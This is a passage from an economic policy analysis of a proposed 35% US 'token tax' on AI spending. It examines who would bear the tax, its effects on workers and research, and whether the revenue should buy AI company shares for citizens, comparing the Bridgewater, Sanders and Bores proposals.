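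Even with credits for resellers, Congress would have to decide whether to refund the retailer's $105 in tax. Under a value-added tax, the retailer would subtract that amount from the tax it charges on shoes. A token tax doesn't apply to shoes, so the retailer has nothing to subtract it from. If Congress gave every business a refund, only consumers' own AI purchases would be taxed. If it gave no refund, the tax would stay in the price of the shoes. A bill that aims to tax business use should give credits for AI that a company resells, but not for AI that it uses to run its business. Countries with a value-added tax also refund it on exports. Congress could do the same with a token tax for the design firm competing with Canada, but someone would have to work out how much AI went into each design.

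### What more expensive AI does to workers

A token tax protects a worker's job only to the extent that it raises the price her employer pays for AI. If AI companies passed the whole tax on to buyers, AI would have to cost less than about $79,700 before tax to replace the worker who costs $107,650. If buyers' prices rose by only 25%, AI costing up to about $86,000 before tax could replace her. If AI companies absorbed the whole tax, it would give her employer no reason to keep her. Supporters can't promise both that AI shareholders will pay the tax and that it will save many jobs, because the part shareholders pay doesn't raise the price of AI for employers.

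Higher AI prices also raise the cost of employing people who use AI in their work. If a programmer costs her employer $200,000 and uses $40,000 of AI a year, a 25% rise in AI prices adds $10,000 to the cost of employing her with the same tools. The employer may absorb the increase or offset some of it by giving her a smaller raise. It may also hire one fewer programmer next year.

Economists have a standard formula for combining these effects. It assumes competitive employers and unchanged wages, and like the incidence rule it is an approximation for large price changes:

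Change in demand for workers = AI's share of costs × rise in AI prices × (S − D)

S measures how easily the employer can swap AI for people, as the percentage change in the ratio of workers to AI when their relative price changes by 1%. D is the demand elasticity for whatever the employer sells. If a call center spends 20% of its costs on AI and AI prices rise by 25%, the first two terms multiply to 5%. With S = 2 and D = 1, the call center employs about 5% more people. A design studio with the same costs might find it harder to replace AI with people and lose more customers when it raises prices. With S = 0.5 and D = 1.3, it would employ about 4% fewer people. Competition from untaxed foreign firms raises D, which makes the tax worse for workers.

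Nobody has measured S for current AI across the economy, and the dispute over the tax is partly about the value of S. Pringle (2026) reports in *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang* that Gates thinks a tax would slow the move away from human labor "a little" and raise money for retraining. Huang, whose company sells the chips that AI runs on, replies that companies hire more people when they become more productive. If he is right about most employers, a token tax would reduce employment. The formula allows for that conclusion, although Huang has a financial interest in it.

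Slowing automation could help workers even if it didn't save their jobs permanently. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) explain that if demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and new ones choose other fields, so employers lay off fewer people. They add that junior jobs are partly apprenticeships. Employers have too little reason to create these jobs because the workers they train may leave for a competitor, and AI that does junior work could make this problem worse. Both arguments support slowing automation somewhat, but the economists suggest encouraging or subsidizing employers to coordinate on training, which would address the training problem without taxing every other use of AI.

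### The case against taxing business inputs

Most economists dislike taxes on what businesses buy from each other, largely because of a theorem. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain conditions, a government should leave those purchases untaxed even if it cares a great deal about inequality. Taxing those purchases makes businesses choose production methods that use more resources than necessary. The government can reach the same distribution of income with taxes on wages and consumption, and have more left to distribute.

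For example, an insurer might be able to process a batch of claims with $100 of AI or $120 of staff time. Without a tax, it chooses AI. A 35% tax raises the cost of AI to $135, so the insurer uses staff instead. The government collects no token tax, and the extra $20 spent on processing is wasted.

The strength of this objection to a token tax depends on how well the theorem's conditions hold. One condition is that the government can freely set taxes on wages and consumer goods. Congress has that power but may choose not to use it, in which case a tax on AI may be the only available way to correct a tax code that favors machines. In the insurer's case, about $31 of the $120 for staff might be tax on their wages, and about $12 of the $100 for AI might be tax that the AI company and its employees already pay. Without those taxes, both methods cost about $88, so switching to staff wastes almost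 nothing. But if the staff time had cost $130, the token tax would still have caused the switch and wasted about $8. The tax code's existing bias can justify a tax on inputs, but a 35% rate causes some wasteful switching.

The theorem also requires that businesses make no pure profit (profit beyond what investors need to make the investment worthwhile) or that the government tax all of it away. AI companies with few competitors may earn such profits, and in the example of the $10 model, a token tax takes some of them. But a company with market power already charges more than its costs, so customers already use less AI than they should, and the tax reduces their use further. A tax on profits would eventually apply to the same profits without raising the price of AI.

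The last important condition is that markets work well, without side effects on others. Rapid layoffs that overwhelm a town, or the loss of junior jobs that train future experts, would be such side effects. They would justify taxing the uses of AI that cause them, but not a hospital's use of AI to read scans that nobody was available to read.

In *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) accept that the tax system will have to rely less on labor, but want to distinguish final AI services from productive investment. (Korinek sits unpaid on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.) Irwin and colleagues' exemption for business purchases draws on Korinek and Lockwood's work. The exemption avoids most of the waste, but it would also remove most of the revenue if businesses buy most of the AI. If consumers bought a fifth of all AI, the exemption would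 shrink the tax base by four-fifths.

Muresiano and his coauthor Daniel Bunn, of the Tax Foundation, also see a token tax as a step backward that would penalize companies for adopting new technology. Early in the Industrial Revolution, the US relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because it was easier to collect money at ports and distilleries than from every person and business. New technology later made broad taxes on income and consumption possible. This history shows that Congress has better-designed taxes available. The main practical argument for taxing AI directly is that Congress may not use them in time.

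### Whether the tax would reach the people who gain from AI

Who should bear the cost depends on who gains from AI, and nobody knows that yet. Dynan and colleagues work through four scenarios for the next thirty years. In the first, AI raises productivity growth by 0.5 percentage points a year, and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, the growth is the same but only the top fifth of earners benefit. The third adds job losses that leave the number of workers 2% lower. In the fourth, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth.

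A token tax suits none of these scenarios especially well. In the first, it would raise prices for the people gaining from AI, so a general tax could raise the money with less waste. In the fourth, the winners would be owners of capital, but they would bear mainly the part of the tax that AI companies and other businesses didn't pass on. With buyers bearing 75% of the tax, much of it could end up in the prices that laid-off workers pay for groceries and insurance.

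The fourth scenario also shows how much the federal debt could depend on how capital is taxed. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra income would be taxed at about 15%, compared with an average of 25.9% for households in the top fifth. At 15%, the extra growth would lower the federal debt in thirty years by 49% of GDP. If the extra income were split between labor and capital and taxed at 25.9%, the debt would fall by 94% of GDP. They warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and that capital can move abroad. Their closing list of possible policies includes higher taxes on capital and public ownership of businesses, but does not separately list a tax on AI use.

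In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, published by the Tax Policy Center and Brookings, Gordon and Patel point out that a token tax falls on all users, productive and wasteful alike, and that its cost can spread through the economy because businesses use AI to make other things. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively. They also see a conflict between slowing AI and raising money.

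They are right that the cost of a token tax would spread, but the costs of payroll and sales taxes spread too, and governments rely on both. This objection most weakens the claim that a token tax would make AI's winners pay. It is a weaker objection to a tax meant to slow automation, because such a tax has to raise prices for business users.

### Research and other uses worth protecting

Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, objects that a token tax would also hit valuable research. A university laboratory with a fixed grant for AI could buy about 20% less AI if prices rose by 25%. A profitable bank can recover 21% of the cost by deducting it from its taxable income, but the university can't, because it doesn't pay corporate income tax on its research. Public hospitals can't either, and start-ups without profits would have to wait until they made some to benefit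 from the deduction. Research also benefits people who never pay for it, so the loss to society from an abandoned experiment can be much larger than the laboratory's own loss.

Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that high taxes drive innovative companies and inventors to other countries and reduce the number of patents. That evidence concerns taxes on income and profits, which a company can lower by moving. Moving wouldn't lower a token tax based on where the customer is billed. The greater risk is that the tax leaves less money for developing new models and discourages customers from experimenting. Irwin and colleagues rate a token tax's risk to innovation as low and a corporation tax's as high, but their version of the token tax exempts business purchases and small AI companies, so the rating doesn't apply to a 35% tax on nearly everything.

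Congress could exempt certain uses, as Casar's bill does for some research and nonprofit work. Universities and public hospitals are fairly easy to identify, and a year-end refund would let them buy from any seller at the normal price. Commercial research is harder to exempt, because a drug company could use the same account for marketing and experiments. An exemption for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them would be harder still to apply, because an employer can use the same model for both.

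Irwin and colleagues also suggest phasing the tax in only once AI produces transformative growth or profits, so that cheaper AI can spread first. Dynan and colleagues discuss a similar approach for other policies, which would start automatically when unemployment or capital's share of income passed a set level. Delaying the tax would spare early users, but it would still affect early investors. A company deciding in 2027 whether to build a data center has to consider the tax it might face in 2032, and the tax is most likely to start under the conditions in which the data center would otherwise earn the most.

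## Spending the revenue on AI shares for citizens

Who gains from a token tax depends on how the government spends the revenue. Even if the tax raises everyone's prices, it can leave poorer households better off. As an invented example, suppose the tax costs a family of three $1,500 a year, mostly through higher prices, and costs a richer couple $4,000. If the government then gives every person $1,000 of AI shares, the family gains $1,500 and the couple loses $2,000. If it cuts corporate tax instead, the couple might gain and the family would get very little.

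The family in this example pays in cash and receives shares. Whether it feels better off depends partly on whether it can sell them.

### Jensen's case for shares

Under Bridgewater's plan, citizens would individually own the shares bought with the tax revenue, with no government fund in between. Jensen prefers this to a universal basic income partly because it would limit politicians' power. He also thinks equity gives people a greater part in the economy than cash payments do, according to Hedgeweek.

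Alaska's experience supports Jensen's worry about politicians. The state pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it to help close a budget gap. He couldn't have vetoed shares that Alaskans already held in their own accounts. But Congress could stop buying next year's shares as easily as it could cut next year's basic income, so Jensen's argument applies only to shares the government has already handed out.

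His argument about participation is strongest if shares are a kind of insurance. If AI replaces workers faster than expected, AI profits will probably rise as wages fall, so the shares, unlike a fixed cash payment, will be worth most when people need them most.

The insurance isn't free, though. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that investors already value AI companies on the expectation that wealth will shift from labor to capital. If so, a government that buys shares at the market price pays for that shift in advance. Citizens would earn unusually high returns only if AI companies became more profitable than investors expect.

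The return to citizens also depends on which companies' shares the government buys. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, a newsletter on AI economics, points out that the profits could go to AI developers' suppliers or to businesses that use AI, and that consumers may get much of the benefit through better or cheaper services. A call-center worker could lose her job to AI while her shares in an AI developer lost value because competition had lowered token prices. Windfall Trust suggests buying a broader range of stocks, which would reduce this risk but wouldn't help if most of the gains went to consumers.

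### What the plan leaves open

The trade reports on the plan refer only to "leading AI companies", which could mean a few model developers or could also include chipmakers and cloud companies. Some of these companies may not be publicly listed when the purchases begin. The government can buy a listed company's shares from any willing seller, but to buy shares in a private company it must negotiate a deal, often with the company's consent, and without a public price to judge whether it is overpaying. Even a newly listed company usually offers only a small part of its shares to the public at first.

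The reports also don't specify whether citizens could sell their shares. If they could sell immediately, the plan would be close to a cash payment. People short of money would sell and better-off people would keep their shares, so ownership would shift back toward the rich. Something similar happened in Russia in the early 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small number of wealthy buyers ended up with much of the ownership. But if citizens couldn't sell, laid-off workers couldn't use their shares to pay rent. The plan could let people sell after five years, or sooner if they lose their jobs.

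If each citizen could vote their own shares, control would in practice stay with the founders and large investors, because most small shareholders don't vote. A public manager could vote on everyone's behalf, but that would bring back some of the political influence Jensen wants to avoid. Windfall Trust explains that Bearer-Friend and Polcz prefer a public fund to individual ownership because the public would lose its influence over how the companies behave if the shares were handed out.

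### What $600 billion would buy

$600 billion divided among about 343 million US residents is about $1,750 each. People would get that once if the estimate is a total for the years to 2030, or could get it every year if the estimate is for 2030 alone. Limiting the plan to adult citizens would raise the amount to roughly $2,500 each.

Actual grants would probably be smaller. In the planning scenarios for 2030, net revenue of $142 billion to $267 billion would buy about $410 to $780 of shares per resident that year. If the $600 billion is a multi-year total and AI spending doubles every year, most of the grant money would also arrive in the later years. Assuming the tax didn't change anyone's behavior, grants would rise from about $120 per resident in 2027 to about $930 in 2030.

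A grant of $1,750 would provide very little income. Someone who sold 4% of their shares each year would get about $70 in the first year. Ten yearly grants of $1,750, growing at 7% a year, would build up to about $24,000. Selling 4% of that would bring in a little under $1,000, which would help but wouldn't replace a wage.

The size of the citizens' combined stake would depend on which companies count as leading AI companies. Senator Sanders values half of the AI companies covered by his bill at $7 trillion, which implies about $14 trillion for all of them. At those prices, $600 billion would buy about 4%. But OpenAI and Anthropic each announced plans to list on the stock market at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. If the government bought shares only in those two, $600 billion would buy about 30% of each.

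The US government has little experience of buying shares on this scale. According to Fortune (2026), between January 2025 and July 2026 it made 30 investments worth a total of $27 billion in companies such as Intel and U.S. Steel. Bridgewater's estimate is 22 times that total.

### Competing uses of the money

A dollar spent on shares can't also pay for Bridgewater's other two suggestions, tax cuts for workers and support for people who lose their jobs. The table shows what the $267 billion from the more optimistic planning scenario would fund if all of it went to a single use. The $30,000 payment is an assumption.

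| Use of $267 billion a year | Who benefits | What each person gets |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Every resident | About $780 of shares |
| Payroll tax cut | Workers and their employers | About $970 in total on a $50,000 wage |
| Support for displaced workers | 8.9 million people | $30,000 |

If Congress split the money equally among three uses, it would give everyone about $260 of shares, cut the payroll tax rate by about 0.6 percentage points, and give about 3 million displaced workers $30,000 each.

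The payroll tax cut would better address Bridgewater's complaint that the tax system favors AI over people, because it would make workers cheaper to employ. Shares wouldn't affect an employer's choice between a worker and an AI system. For someone who has lost her job, $30,000 is far more useful than $780 of stock. Shares make more sense if AI slowly reduces nearly everyone's earnings, because there would be no small group to target.

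Casar rejects broad payments. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he said he finds "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic". He would instead use his token tax to fund jobs through a new Work Protection Administration. His objection also applies to shares, at least if people can sell them, because $780 of stock doesn't provide a job any more than $780 in cash does.

### Whether the purchases would prop up AI stocks

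Some critics suspect that the share purchases would amount to public support for the AI industry. Whether they would depends on whose shares the government buys. Suppose an AI company has 100 shares worth $10 each. The table shows three ways for the public to get 10 shares, ignoring any price change caused by the buying.

| Method | Government pays | Company receives | Public's stake | Original owners have |
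|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys existing shares | $100 | $0 | 10% | $900 of shares and $100 in cash |
| Buys new shares | $100 | $100 | 9.1% | $1,000 of shares |
| Takes new shares as a tax | $0 | $0 | 9.1% | $909 of shares |

When the government buys existing shares, the sellers swap stock for cash of equal value, so owners gain only if the buying pushes up the price. That gain could be large. If the government spent $444 billion in a year on companies worth $14 trillion, it would buy about 3% of their shares. If the price rose by the same percentage, existing owners would be about $444 billion richer. Economists' estimates of how much such buying raises prices vary widely, so the gain could be much smaller or larger.

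The tax would reduce the companies' expected profits. In the earlier example where customers bear 75% of the tax, AI companies and their suppliers would lose about $111 billion a year, or $88 billion after corporate tax. If investors value the companies at 20 times their yearly profit, the total value of their shares would fall by about $1.8 trillion. One year of share purchases would offset only a quarter of that loss.

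So if the companies bear a substantial part of the tax, the plan as a whole leaves their owners worse off, at least in the early years. The critics would be right if the companies can pass nearly all of it on, because customers would then pay for the share purchases and existing shareholders would benefit from the higher stock prices.

The effect on share prices also depends on whether citizens can sell. If most of them sold their shares at once, the sales would largely cancel the effect of the government's buying. If the law made them hold the shares for years, the higher prices would last longer. A ban on selling would therefore help existing owners as well as keep ownership widely spread.

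Buying new shares would give the money to the companies, which could spend it on data centers and better models. This might suit Jensen, who expects AI developers to run short of capital. But it would undo some of the tax's effect on automation, since the government would be taxing the use of AI while funding its development. It would also favor established companies over start-ups that weren't on the government's list.

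Windfall Trust warns that a government with a stake in AI developers has a reason to protect their profits, especially if it owns part of one company and none of its competitors. Bridgewater's plan would give this incentive to voters instead of the Treasury. Few people would oppose a safety rule for the sake of $1,750 in shares, but more might if they each held $24,000.

### Sanders's tax paid in shares

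Sanders and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, have also proposed giving the public a financial stake in AI. Sanders would take the shares without buying them. Bores's AI Dividend would combine a token tax with stakes in AI companies, and would also fund things other than shares.

| | Bridgewater | Sanders | Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government takes | 35% of AI spending, in cash | Half of each company's AI business, once, in shares | A "modest" token tax, plus equity stakes |
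| Who pays at first | AI companies or their customers | Existing shareholders | Business users of AI; for the stakes, it depends on the terms |
| What the public gets | Shares | Yearly payments and other spending | Payments, training and public infrastructure |
| What the yield depends on most | AI sales | AI share prices | The tax rate and the economic triggers |

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18, 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The bill would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, including those that run data centers or make advanced robots, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). A company such as Alphabet would have to separate its AI business from its other businesses, and the public would own half of the AI business.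 Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund.

The companies would pay in newly issued shares, so each existing share would represent a smaller part of the business. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the framework behind the bill, conclude that shareholders would bear most of the cost. That is plausible for the companies that exist today, because a one-time charge, unlike a token tax, doesn't rise with each token sold and so gives them little reason to raise their prices. Without higher AI prices, employers would have little added reason to keep workers.

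Future investors would react more strongly. A start-up with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, but with another $1 million it would have to give up half the company, so it would have a strong reason to stay below the threshold or split itself up. Investors would also pay less for young companies if success meant losing half of them. Windfall Trust adds that a government that has taken shares once might do it again, and that this risk could drive investors away before it happens. A phased rate would remove the sudden jump at $200 million, but not the fear of a second tax.

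The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, for direct payments and other purposes. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per resident if all of it went to direct payments. To raise the money, the fund would probably have to sell shares or borrow, since fast-growing companies tend to pay small dividends. If it sold 5% of its holdings every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz write that it could regularly sell shares without diluting its influence. In their law review article, they instead propose that the fund keep its shares and borrow against them, which is riskier if prices crash.

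Knowing how many shares the fund would get wouldn't require a forecast of AI sales, but the value of those shares could change quickly. A 30% fall in AI stocks would cut the fund's value by $2.1 trillion and the yearly payout from $350 billion to $245 billion. A token tax could keep raising money through a crash if customers kept using AI.

The bill would also face a legal challenge. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision supports taxes paid in something other than cash, but it doesn't settle whether Congress can take half of a company.

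OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not 50%. He and President Trump later indicated that a voluntary arrangement was being developed. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to give the public nonvoting shares, or contracts that a later administration could cancel. The share purchases Bridgewater proposes wouldn't depend on the companies' goodwill in the same way, at least for companies already publicly listed.

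### Bores's AI Dividend

Bores would wait for signs of economic harm. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists the triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling or stagnant pay in affected industries, or rapid productivity growth from AI without matching job growth. Once the economy met the thresholds, the money would go to direct payments, education and help for workers changing jobs, and public infrastructure for governing AI safely.

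The triggers are meant to reduce political discretion, which is also Jensen's aim, but someone still has to write them and could choose the wrong measure. The share of Americans working or looking for work has gradually fallen since 2000, largely because the population is aging. A formula based on that share could start the payments because more people had retired. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would be better, though it would miss the recent graduates who may be among the first to lose out.

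The yield is hard to predict without a tax rate. If "modest" meant 3%, the $50 billion a year estimated earlier would come to about $145 per resident, before any spending on training or infrastructure. The equity stakes could add more, but if the government had to buy them, the purchases would initially use up some of that revenue.

The timing of the tax matters as much as its rate. If the government collected the tax only after a trigger was met, it would have no reserve when layoffs began. If it collected earlier and saved the money, it could pay displaced workers immediately, but it would be taxing AI before there was evidence of harm.
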